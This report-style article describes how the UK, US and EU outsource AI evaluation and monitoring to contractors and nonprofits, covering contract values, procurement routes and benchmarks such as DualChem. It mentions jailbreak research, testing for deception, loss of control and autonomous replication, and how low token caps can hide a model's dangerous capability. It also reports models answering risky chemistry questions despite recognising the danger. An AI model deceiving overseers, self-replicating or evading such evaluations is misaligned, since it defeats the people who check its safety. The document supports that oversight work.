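# Outsourcing government AI monitoring to nonprofits and contractors

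## What government AI monitoring involves and who can do it

Government AI monitoring is the systematic collection and interpretation of evidence about what AI systems can do, what risks they carry, how people use them and how the field is developing. Its purpose is to inform officials' decisions. Governments do part of this work with their own staff and outsource much of the rest. Outsourcing covers any arrangement in which an outside body does the work, whether under a contract, a grant or a research agreement, or because officials rely on data the body publishes.

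Whittlestone and Clark (2021) made an early argument for such monitoring in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. They observed that governments used inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic data to plan roads, but had no comparable measures for AI and learned about it mainly by convening experts, which was slow and haphazard. They distinguished measurement, which is gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which is repeating the measurement over time so that changes become visible.

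Their example was facial recognition. In 2018 an academic project, Gender Shades, tested commercial systems once and found that they performed unevenly across genders and skin types. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency, followed in 2019 with a study of more than a hundred systems. Gender Shades had built on a dataset and a method from NIST, so government and outside researchers each drew on the other's work.

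### What governments monitor

Most public attention goes to testing models. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, so models can be compared.

Britain's AI Security Institute, for instance, tested the hacking skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Officials therefore have less time to prepare after a dangerous skill appears in a guarded commercial model before it also appears in an open one, which nobody can recall once it is released.

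A safeguard test measures whether a model withholds information that it should. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes one such test, DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for legitimate or harmful purposes. The American company Scale AI tested about 30 leading models on it. The models usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship.

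Other monitoring requires no access to a model. Analysts count research papers, follow scores on public benchmarks and estimate from technical papers how much computing power a developer used. Stanford University's AI Index, which Whittlestone and Clark cite, found that computer vision made up 31.7% of AI papers on the main preprint server in 2020. Computing power is a useful early signal because capability tends to rise with the computation used in training, particularly for language models. A government that knows who is buying and running large amounts of computing power has some idea of who will soon have a very capable system.

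Finally, monitoring covers incidents, which are cases of harm involving AI systems. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies and civil society groups, launched a database of these cases in 2020, and Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments track them nationally.

### Developing a test, collecting evidence, judging it

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) divides any audit of an AI system into three steps: developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. It uses "audit" broadly, to include evaluations and monitoring. The division is useful because the steps require different skills and different confidential information. Developing a test means deciding which danger matters, writing the tasks and setting the scoring rule. Collecting evidence means running the test on actual models. Judging means deciding what the scores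 imply, for example whether a model is safe to release or a new threat needs a response.

DualChem shows how different bodies can carry out the steps. Scale asked the government which areas of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. Experts then compiled the questions for Scale, evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them, and Scale ran the models. The models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored roughly 67%. That score alone does not show whether a novice with a chatbot could make something dangerous. According to FedScoop, Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, considered that analysis and any resulting decision to be the government's job.

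A government could divide the work on a biology benchmark further. University virologists might write the questions, a commercial laboratory might run them on a dozen models, and government scientists with access to intelligence about weapons programmes would then interpret the scores.

Governments sometimes handle the development step themselves. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST would supply its own exclusive data for grading models in selected areas. According to ML Strategies' summary, a US executive order of June 2026 provides for the government to build classified benchmarks that determine which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give agencies access to those models for up to 30 days before wider release.

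Even unclassified tests need to be kept secret for a practical reason. Models train on vast amounts of public text, and a model that has seen the questions in training will score well without having the skill. Whoever writes a test must therefore be able to keep it private, which is one reason the choice of author matters. Testing methods, however, can be discussed publicly. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites public comment on a draft about measuring "uplift", the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows.

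The evidence a tester can collect also depends on the tester's access to the model. With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and read outputs, much as an ordinary customer does. Gray-box access also shows some internal information, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access also shows the model's internals, such as the numerical parameters it learned in training. Deeper access allows more thorough tests, but it also exposes the developer's most valuable secrets to the tester.

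### The public bodies

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) grew out of the 2023 Frontier AI Taskforce. The government changed its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, which techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) links to a stronger focus on security risks. It tests leading models before and after release, and lists £66 million in annual funding and more than 100 technical staff. In July 2026 the government moved it from the science and technology department to the centre of government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

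The American counterpart, part of NIST, began as the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST, the Commerce Secretary re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name matches a September order in which President Trump told agencies to replace "AI" with "SI", as reported in Giella (2026), *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its job is to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators and to lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The center is small for that job. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it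 is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. The Commission established it in a January 2024 decision, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). Unlike CAISSI, it does not rely on developers' voluntary cooperation. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It may not have enough staff to use these powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*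 cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### The outside bodies

An outside evaluator is an organisation that tests AI models and is neither the developer nor part of government. Some are nonprofits, such as METR in California, which measures how well AI systems complete long tasks on their own. Others are commercial firms, such as Scale AI, which builds testing tools for companies and governments. Data organisations such as Epoch AI instead compile figures on models, chips and computing power, which officials can use without commissioning a test. Universities contribute subject experts, new methods and long-running surveys like the AI Index.

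A few organisations are not clearly inside or outside government. Whittlestone and Clark mention MITRE in the United States and the National Physical Laboratory in Britain as having deep links to government. MITRE operates several federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which are privately run but have a long-term relationship with a government sponsor and must follow special conflict-of-interest rules.

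Who selects and pays an organisation is a better guide to its independence than its legal form. Stein and colleagues distinguish between auditors inside the developer, external auditors whom the developer selects or pays, and external auditors independent of the developer, including public bodies and state-appointed auditors. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for finishing the audits. Because the companies hire the auditors, this is not government outsourcing, although officials may well come to rely on the auditors' findings.

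### How work leaves government

In a competitive contract, officials write a specification, invite bids and pay the winner to deliver. In a direct award, the government chooses a supplier without a competition. Procurement law generally permits this only on particular grounds, such as urgency or the lack of any other capable supplier. A direct award saves time, but officials have no rival bids to compare.

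A grant pays for work towards a public purpose and leaves the recipient more freedom in how to do it. The AI Security Institute reports more than £15 million in grant funding for outside research. Under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a US federal laboratory and an outside party do joint research. The laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but US law does not let it pay the partner. A company or nonprofit that signs one must therefore benefit in some other way, perhaps by gaining expertise, reputation or later business. Scale built DualChem under a CRADA, and NIST has announced another with OpenMined, a nonprofit. In the last route, officials read and use what an outside body has published, without any agreement.

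These routes give governments very different degrees of control. The terms below are the usual ones, and individual agreements vary.

| Route | Scope of the work | Ownership of results | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive contract | Government writes the specification | Contract terms decide; government can ask for full rights | Government can require its approval |
| Direct award | Government sets it, often in talks with the supplier | As in a competitive contract, but with less bargaining power | Government can require its approval |
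| Grant | Government sets the theme; the recipient designs the research | Recipient usually owns them; government often keeps a right of use | Recipient usually decides |
| CRADA | Both parties agree a joint plan | The agreement divides the rights | The agreement decides; US law allows some results to stay confidential for up to five years |
| Published data | Outside body decides | Outside body owns them; its licence governs reuse | Outside body decides |

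Whittlestone and Clark accepted that governments would subcontract some monitoring, provided that governments set the objectives and kept the core infrastructure, such as combined datasets and search tools. A well-drafted contract can meet both conditions. A government that relies on published data can meet the second only by building its own store of the data, and it still cannot choose what the publisher measures next.

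### Four views and where they part

One view is that outside organisations should do most of the monitoring, because they already have the specialists and tools that governments struggle to acquire. A second is that government staff should do it, so that the state builds its own expertise and doesn't depend on another organisation's priorities. Stein and colleagues take a third view, that the work should be divided by risk and by stage, with public bodies taking the most critical and sensitive parts. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a fourth approach, in which accredited private auditors do the testing, paid through industry fees and assigned by a neutral intermediary.

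The disagreement is partly about whether outside work is still cheaper and quicker once a government has paid for people who can specify and check it. It is also about conflicts of interest, since an evaluator may depend for money or access on the companies whose models it tests. Views also differ on how much outsiders may see of a developer's secrets or a state's intelligence, and how much of what they find they may publish. The last point of disagreement is how badly a government suffers when an outside partner takes up other work, changes owners or closes down.

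## What outside organisations have done for governments so far

Much of the paid work is on public record because governments usually have to publish a notice when they award a sizeable contract. Britain has the longest record. Its first AI contracts lasted two or three months, and officials chose the suppliers without a competition. Later contracts were often larger, and suppliers competed for some. The United States has relied on a research agreement with Scale AI and on standing agreements to buy chemistry and biology tests. The European Union combined its needs in a single six-part tender. The notices give the task, the price and the supplier, but seldom show how good the finished work was or what officials did with it.

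### Britain's eleven partners

When Ian Hogarth took over as chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce in June 2023, Britain's science department employed one full-time researcher on frontier AI (the most capable models of the day). The government was due to host an international AI Safety Summit at the start of November and wanted research to present there. The Taskforce hired quickly, but it also used outside organisations from the start. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) argued that a neutral third party had to develop technical evaluations, because AI companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". This is a reason not to leave testing to developers, but it does not favour contractors over civil servants, and the Taskforce used both.

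The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) had eleven partners by 30 October, when it published its second report. ARC Evals, a nonprofit that later became METR, was to assess risks just beyond the abilities of current models, with help from the research nonprofits Redwood Research and RAND. Apollo Research worked on deceptive behaviour and the loss of human control over AI systems. Trail of Bits, a security firm, covered hacking, and Gryphon Scientific brought expertise in biosecurity. The Collective Intelligence Project was to develop tests of social effects, and the Center for AI Safety would help the Taskforce reach the wider scientific community. OpenMined was building software that lets researchers in different organisations study AI systems. The other two partners, Advai and Faculty, were British technology companies.

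These partnerships took different forms. Trail of Bits and Faculty had paid contracts, while the Collective Intelligence Project seconded its two founders, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, to the Taskforce. The number of partners is therefore a poor guide to how much work the government outsourced. The Taskforce and its partners prepared a research programme together. The Taskforce planned to present the first results at the summit in ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress.

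### Contracts without a competition

Contracts Finder (2023), a government register of contracts, records a direct award of £487,325 to Faculty for work between 5 September and 3 November 2023. The period ended just after the summit. The description is a single line about AI safety research services and Faculty's "unique capability".

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed the Taskforce, gave almost the same justification for awarding a contract directly to Trail of Bits. It said that, for technical reasons, only Trail of Bits could supply the service, but it did not explain those reasons. The contract, signed on 18 September, appears in DSIT's *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023). It paid £406,100 for structured evaluations of cyber capabilities, which test what a model can do in tasks such as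 finding and exploiting software flaws. The title labels the work "Phase 1B, Month 2-3", so there was presumably an earlier phase.

Three more direct awards followed in the first eighteen days of January 2024, by which time the Taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute. The largest went to Faculty again. DSIT (2024) listed four subjects for that contract:

- multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text
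- a "jailbreaking pipeline", jailbreaks being prompts that get around a model's safeguards
- the obfuscation of biological data, which DSIT did not explain further
- spear-phishing, in which a fraudster writes a deceptive message for one particular victim

The second award went to FutureHouse, a San Francisco nonprofit, for what DSIT (2024) called "tool-enabled bio evals". These test what a model can do in biology when it can use other software. A model that cannot answer a question from memory may still be able to answer it with a database or a design program, so a test without tools can understate the danger.

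Pattern Labs, an American company, received the third award, for cyber evaluation, analysis of safeguards and advice. DSIT (2024) first valued the work at £195,434. In April, about two months after the work began, it moved the end date to 25 April and raised the value by half, to £293,151. It gave no reason in the public notice. The institute may have wanted more work than it had planned, or the original work may have cost more than expected.

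The claim that there was only one capable supplier each time was at least plausible in 2023, when very few organisations had tested advanced models for dangerous skills. The market then grew quickly, and the institute received eighteen bids when it looked for a partner on cyber and autonomous capabilities in 2025. That contract was much larger and covered more ground, so the bids don't prove that a rival could have done Trail of Bits' job two years earlier, but they make the same justification harder to accept for similar work today.

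### Contracts through the purchasing system

From mid-2024 the institute bought much of its outside research through a dynamic purchasing system, a standing list of approved suppliers that new firms can join. A department can invite suppliers on the list to compete for a job or, in some cases, buy directly from one of them, so a purchase through the system may not have involved a competition.

Deloitte won a competitive contract for chemistry and biology benchmarks in July 2024. According to DSIT's *AI Safety Institute* (2024), four suppliers bid to develop automated tests covering the full range of relevant chemical and biological skills in language models. The notice lists price as the only award criterion, which would be an odd way to choose who writes a weapons-related test. But the same entry appears on the Trail of Bits contract, which had no other bidders, so it may just be a default.

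Faculty's third contract, which began in November 2024, concerned safeguards. The institute was building threat models, structured accounts of how an attacker might defeat a system's defences and what harm could follow. It asked for a partner to map the points and methods of attack and the existing protections in selected closed models. DSIT (2024) expected the supplier to be a "significant strategic collaborator" of the institute's safeguards team. The institute would use Faculty's findings directly to assess how secure these systems were.

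Faculty earned about £1.84 million across its three contracts. The first covered general research services, the second covered jailbreaks, and the third covered a defined piece of work for a named team. By then, officials could say much more precisely what they wanted.

In October 2024 the institute also hired a company called Smarter Society to administer a fund for obtaining evaluations, because it wanted to "massively increase" the number in its collection. The fund also related to research on refusals (whether models decline harmful requests) and jailbreaks. DSIT (2025) valued the award at £2.3 million, within a range of up to £5.3 million. It published the notice on 9 October 2025, more than six months after the contract had ended. The notice names Smarter Society but none of the people or organisations that wrote the evaluations, so readers cannot tell from it who shaped what the institute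 measured.

The largest evaluation contract followed in July 2025. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records an award of £5 million to Rethink Priorities UK, a research nonprofit, for research and evaluations to support decisions about AI security risks. This was double the initial estimate of £2.5 million. Thirteen of the eighteen bidders were small or medium-sized enterprises. Officials scored bids 70% on quality, 20% on price and 10% on social value, meaning wider benefits to the community. Contracts Finder (2026) lists another research contract bought through the same system, worth £348,959, for January to July 2026.

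Most of this work supplied the institute with tests and research for its own use. The institute still did a lot of testing itself, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on its studies of more than 30 advanced systems over two years. Britain's contracts therefore fall mainly under test development, the first of the three steps that Stein and colleagues distinguish.

### Checking the institute's methods, and measuring AI more widely

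Two later British contracts had other purposes. In one, the institute paid SaferAI, a French AI risk management organisation, £63,542.92 in October 2025 to review its risk assessment methods. The sum is small, but the task is unusual, because a public body that tests companies has few peers who can point out weaknesses in its reasoning.

Little public information exists about the review. The notice, DSIT's *Justification* (2025), describes the work in one line and explains the direct award by a lack of competition "for technical reason". It does not state whether SaferAI could publish its findings. Officials chose their own reviewer without a competition, which makes the review a weaker public check on the institute, though the review may still have been useful to staff.

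The other contract was far larger. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) announced a direct award of £10.5 million, excluding tax, to the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, for four years from April 2026. The laboratory was to set up a centre to speed up the creation of testing tools and run a research programme on good practice and performance measures, with a focus on highly capable systems. It would also help companies develop and check products for AI assurance, which means showing that an AI system works as claimed, and share knowledge among the assurance industry, measurement scientists and foreign partners.

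Much of that work supports an industry, and only part of it is government monitoring, but it could still improve monitoring. Two laboratories that test the same model often get different scores because they phrase the questions differently or allow the model different numbers of attempts. Agreed measurement practices would make such results easier to compare.

DSIT's notices give the following values, dates and procedures for these eleven contracts.

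| Supplier | Work | Value | Period or signing date | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | AI safety research | £487,325 | Sept–Nov 2023 | Direct award |
| Trail of Bits | Cyber evaluations | £406,100 | Signed Sept 2023 | Direct award |
| Faculty | Four research subjects, including jailbreaks | £1,054,475 | Jan–Apr 2024 | Direct award |
| FutureHouse | Biology evaluations with tools | £235,084 | Signed Jan 2024 | Direct award |
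| Pattern Labs | Cyber evaluation, safeguards, advice | £195,434, later £293,151 | Feb–Apr 2024 | Direct award |
| Deloitte | Chemistry and biology benchmarks | £400,000 | Signed July 2024 | Purchasing system, 4 bids |
| Smarter Society | Running the evaluation fund | £2,300,000 | Oct 2024–Mar 2025 | Purchasing system |
| Faculty | Map of attacks and safeguards | £298,630 | Nov 2024–Mar 2025 | Purchasing system |
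| Rethink Priorities UK | Cyber and autonomy research and evaluations | £5,000,000 | Signed July 2025 | Purchasing system, 18 bids |
| SaferAI | Review of the institute's risk methods | £63,542.92 | Signed Oct 2025 | Direct award |
| National Physical Laboratory | Centre for AI Measurement | £10,500,000 | Apr 2026–Mar 2030 | Direct award |

They total about £21 million, and the National Physical Laboratory accounts for half. Roughly three-quarters of the rest went through the purchasing system. So evaluations and research have moved away from direct awards, but this shift depends heavily on one contract, the £5 million for Rethink Priorities.

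Britain has also used grants, mainly to widen the range of subjects it covers. The programme described in AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) funded research on how society can manage the changes that AI brings, and left the safety of the models themselves to other work. Testing a model alone would not reveal, for example, that a hospital or bank could fail because too many of its processes depend on that model. The grants were open to researchers in universities, company laboratories and civil society.

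### The American agreements

The US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, signed a research agreement with Scale AI in February 2025. Scale was the first outside evaluator the institute authorised to assess models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Scale set out the plan in *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI*. The company and the institute would develop tests together, in subjects that might include mathematics, reasoning and coding. Developers of any size could then choose to have Scale test their model once, and could choose whether to share the results with a network of AI safety institutes in several countries. Scale summarised the arrangement as government creating the benchmarks and independent bodies doing the testing.

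The first benchmark from the agreement, DualChem, appeared about twenty months later. It covers chemistry, which was not among the subjects Scale had mentioned, and the work was divided differently. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) explains that CAISSI and other government specialists informed the test's scope and question categories. Chemists wrote the questions, so the government left most of the writing to others.

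The questions cover designing molecules, synthesising and purifying them, checking the result, and handling information. All of them are ambiguous. Many older safety tests instead use openly malicious requests, which are easier for a model to recognise and which a careful attacker would avoid.

The researchers also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who got about 32% of the tasks right unaided and about 48% with help from a language model. That is a large gain for people who already had some training. The assisted score is also close to the 50% that the models averaged alone, so the participants may have added little to the model's answers. A written test cannot show whether they could have done the work in a laboratory.

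In another part of the study, models rated how serious the potential for misuse was in particular cases, and their ratings agreed only weakly with those of human experts. This helps explain why Sehwag found only a weak link between recognising a risk and refusing to answer. A model that can detect that a question is sensitive, but not how sensitive, can't reliably decide when to refuse. If its developer made it refuse more often, it would also refuse many legitimate chemists. Sehwag concludes that safeguards based on refusal may not be enough on their own.

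The US institute also wanted suppliers it could call on repeatedly for biology and chemistry work. It used a basic ordering agreement, which sets the general terms before the agency knows exactly what it will need. The agency commits money only when it later places separate task orders. GovSignals' *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* describes the invitation to bid, which provided for several such agreements, each lasting one year with four optional one-year extensions.

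SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in Massachusetts, received one of these agreements on 14 August 2025. Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA* lists a ceiling of $3 million and a first task order, in October, worth about $332,000, or 11% of the ceiling. Signature Science (2025), a Texas company with experience of biological and chemical threats, announced in October that the institute had selected it for an agreement of the same kind. With two suppliers under agreement, the institute can compare their proposals for a new test or turn to one if the other is busy.

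The AI Safety Institute issued the invitation before the government renamed the institute in June 2025. The awards came after the renaming, so this line of work evidently continued.

OpenMined, the nonprofit with which NIST has announced a CRADA, had been one of the British Taskforce's eleven partners in 2023.

### The European Union's six lots

The EU AI Office needed outside help for a different reason. It enforces a law, so its findings can lead to orders and fines. The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, links the work to the AI Act's articles on monitoring, evaluation and corrective measures. A company facing such a measure has a strong incentive to challenge the test behind it, so the quality of a contractor's work matters more here than where developers cooperate voluntarily.

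The tender was worth €9,080,000 in all, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter's *AI Office Tender*. The money came from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, and bids were due by 25 August 2025, as BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) reported. Five of the six lots each deal with one kind of risk:

- Lot 1: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
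- Lot 2: offensive hacking
- Lot 3: loss of control over AI systems
- Lot 4: harmful manipulation of people
- Lot 5: sociotechnical risks, which arise from the way AI systems and society affect each other

The contractors for these five lots do the same kinds of work, in varying amounts. They hold workshops with the Office to work out how harm could occur, and use the results to produce scenarios and thresholds. They develop new tests that remain private to the Commission, and fit existing public tests into the same framework. They write a standard procedure and a reporting template for risk assessments. On request, they do more demanding work such as uplift studies and red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. They regularly brief the Office on new models, incidents, safeguards and ways of drawing out a model's abilities.

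Lot 6 provides the tools for all of this. Its contractor supplies software, cloud computing support and a method for running many kinds of benchmark, especially those for agents, which are AI systems that use other software to carry out tasks in several steps. Agent benchmarks are hard to run because each needs a working environment, such as a simulated computer network, for the agent to act in. With a shared system, each contractor does not have to build its own.

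The European contractors have a wider role than most of the British ones because they help to judge evidence. They do this by helping to set thresholds, the levels at which a capability or risk requires a response. The Office takes part in the workshops and alone holds the enforcement powers. But if its staff lack the expertise to challenge a proposed threshold, the contractor's view may in practice determine where it is set.

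A consortium led by FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, won Lot 1. Its other members are SecureBio and SaferAI, and it has three subcontractors: GovAI, which researches AI governance; Nemesys Insights, which specialises in CBRN threats; and Equistamp, which builds evaluations. They will work with the Office for three years on threat models, benchmarks and assessments of advanced models (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on Lot 4, where it will do red-teaming on harmful manipulation.

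SecureBio (2026) says that, for its share of the work, it will adapt its existing tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and write new ones for biological threats that existing tests don't cover. It will also have human experts take tests so that the Office can compare a model's score with theirs. A score of 40%, for example, can look weak even when it is higher than specialists' scores. Finally, SecureBio will develop software to run the biology tests the same way on each new model.

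The budget is modest. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post written to encourage bidders, puts Lot 1 at €1.8 million and the hacking lot at €2 million. Over three years, Lot 1 comes to €600,000 a year for six organisations covering four classes of weapon. SecureBio's use of existing tests makes sense on that budget, but it also means the Office will inherit some of the choices SecureBio made for other clients.

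Lot 5 went to Technopolis Group, a research and policy consultancy. Its partners include the Dutch research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult and Spark, along with academics from Leiden and Oxford. Besides the common tasks, Technopolis is to design technical tools for checking compliance. Work began in January 2026 and will run to the end of 2028. Technopolis had earlier helped the Office prepare the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the Act, so it knows the rules well.

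FAR.AI announced its selection on 2 February 2026, six months before the Office's enforcement powers began. That left little time to agree on a risk model, write private tests and try them on real systems. The Office can expect most of the results during the first years of enforcement.

### Reports, universities and published data

Some monitoring work consists of assessing other people's research. The *International AI Safety Report* reviews the scientific evidence on advanced AI for governments, and Britain pays Mila, an academic AI research institute in Montreal, to help produce it. Mila helped deliver the interim report of May 2024 and the first full report of January 2025. For the next edition, it received £720,000 to cover June 2025 to March 2026, according to DSIT's *International Resource* (2025).

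The contract requires Mila to find, hire and pay the technical specialists who write the report and the designers, proofreaders and copy editors who finish it. The British institute keeps the secretariat. The chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chooses the writing group, decides the final scope and manages the drafting.

The government made this award without a competition and explained why in unusual detail in an earlier notice, also titled *International Resource* (DSIT, 2025). Ministers had appointed Bengio directly as chair. DSIT considered it essential that the writers answer to him, and hiring them through Mila, his own institute, would create that link. It also cited Mila's expertise and its concentration of researchers in deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. The first reason made a competition pointless because no other bidder could offer Bengio's institute, so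 ministers had in effect chosen the supplier when they appointed him.

The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists five Mila staff among those who worked on it, but the Crown owns the text, and anyone may reuse it under an open licence. If Mila withdrew, Britain would still have the reports and the secretariat, but it would need a new way to employ the writers.

In 2024 Singapore designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its national AI safety institute. Britain instead built its institute inside a ministry and brought in academics through grants, secondments and contracts.

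Government use of published data is the hardest form of outsourcing to trace because it produces no procurement notices. Epoch AI, Stanford's AI Index, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publish figures or analysis on AI.

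## The case for using outside organisations

Supporters of outsourcing argue that governments should use the skill that already exists elsewhere, though they do not usually claim that governments can do without their own experts. The Frontier AI Taskforce wrote in 2023 that leading on AI safety "does not mean starting from scratch or working alone". In its tender, the European Commission asked for "suitable third-party contractors" to help the EU AI Office assess the risks of general-purpose models. Scale AI went further when it announced its American agreement, arguing that without outside testers, governments would have to build their own testing infrastructure, a "costly and time-consuming project" that would probably not keep up with demand. Scale sells testing, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the arguments for it can be judged separately.

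### Rare skills, needed now and then

A small public body can't easily employ several people in each field that AI testing requires. A good biology test needs someone who knows where beginners go wrong in a laboratory, a good hacking test needs someone who breaks into computer systems for a living, and both need engineers who can build a test that runs reliably. In December 2025, the American testing centre sought specialists including cyber and biosecurity experts, structural biologists, AI engineers and measurement researchers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. The centre was open to guest researchers and collaborations with nonprofits as well as new federal employees.

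Britain's first partnerships show that outside organisations can bring rare experience. Heidy Khlaaf, who was to lead the work at Trail of Bits, had led the safety evaluation of OpenAI's code-writing model, Codex, while working there. ARC Evals had tested OpenAI and Anthropic systems before release for "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly the ability to copy themselves and cope with obstacles without human help. The Frontier AI Taskforce announced both partnerships after eleven weeks of work, when hardly anyone had done this kind of testing. A government gets this expertise only if the experts do the work themselves and officials can tell a real specialist from a supplier with a good sales pitch.

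Some of these skills are also needed only occasionally. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes testing in three tiers:

- Automated tests come first. They take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting.
- If the results suggest a relevant increase in a dangerous capability, staff add manual work and some expert red-teaming, which takes another week or two.
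- A large jump in capability, or a worrying result in the second tier, leads to full red-teaming and sometimes an uplift study. This can take several weeks.

A permanent team for the third tier might have little to do between alarms. The European Commission avoids this by ordering such work from its contractors on demand, and the American ordering agreement with SecureBio works the same way.

This argument weakens if alarms become frequent, because a government that needs red-teaming for every major release has steady work for a permanent team. The specialists, such as virologists, must also be available at short notice. There may be little time to test a model before release, so the AI Security Institute designs its tests and drafts its reports before the model arrives.

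### Pay and hiring rules

The Frontier AI Taskforce said its hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join the government, and admitted, "We can't compete on compensation". Hiring procedures were another obstacle. In 2024, the AI Security Institute approached the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The institute wanted to hire people who were being pursued by many employers and had firm expectations about how recruitment should work.

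An outside organisation can set its own salaries and hiring process, and the government can pay it to do the recruiting. For the *International AI Safety Report*, DSIT wanted an organisation able to "identify, source and recruit the experts", although it had other reasons for choosing Mila.

The EU AI Office is the clearest case of outside help arriving before new staff. In *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (July 2026), the European Commission estimated that the Office would have about 40 openings for contract staff during 2027. The posts depended on budget negotiations, and the Commission reserved the right to postpone or stop recruitment. By August 2026, when its enforcement powers began, the Office had brought in Technopolis and chosen FAR.AI's consortium.

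Britain's experience is less favourable to this argument. The Taskforce's researchers had three years of frontier AI experience between them in June 2023 and 150 years by the end of October. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with bringing top technical talent into government although it pays less than the private sector. Governments can also relax their own hiring rules. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* says the civil service can sometimes make an exception to its normal process to bring in people it needs urgently or for a fixed term, and gives AI specialists as an example.

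Slow hiring is therefore a good reason to outsource only if the government can't fix the hiring process and can buy the work sooner than it could recruit. Buying takes time too. More than five months passed between the deadline for European bids and FAR.AI's announcement that it had won.

### Several groups testing separately

A single testing team can miss its own mistakes, such as using flawed questions or giving a model too little time to finish. The AI Security Institute saw "immense and compound value" in approaching evaluation from several angles. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, calls on leading AI companies to bring in several evaluation organisations and let them share where their conclusions differ.

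The AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a study that shows how a second tester can help. Evaluators usually limit how long a model may work on a task. They can cap its tokens, the small pieces of text it reads and writes, or its turns, the steps it takes. The caps keep tests affordable, and with older models, raising them rarely changed the result much.

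The institute and Irregular, a security company, each raised the limits on a selection of their own private hacking tests. The institute allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both found that recent models kept solving more tasks as the limit rose. Models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

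In the institute's tests, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Its staff gave the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over five points per doubling. An evaluator who stopped at 2 million could conclude that the model was far below a danger threshold when it was actually near or past it.

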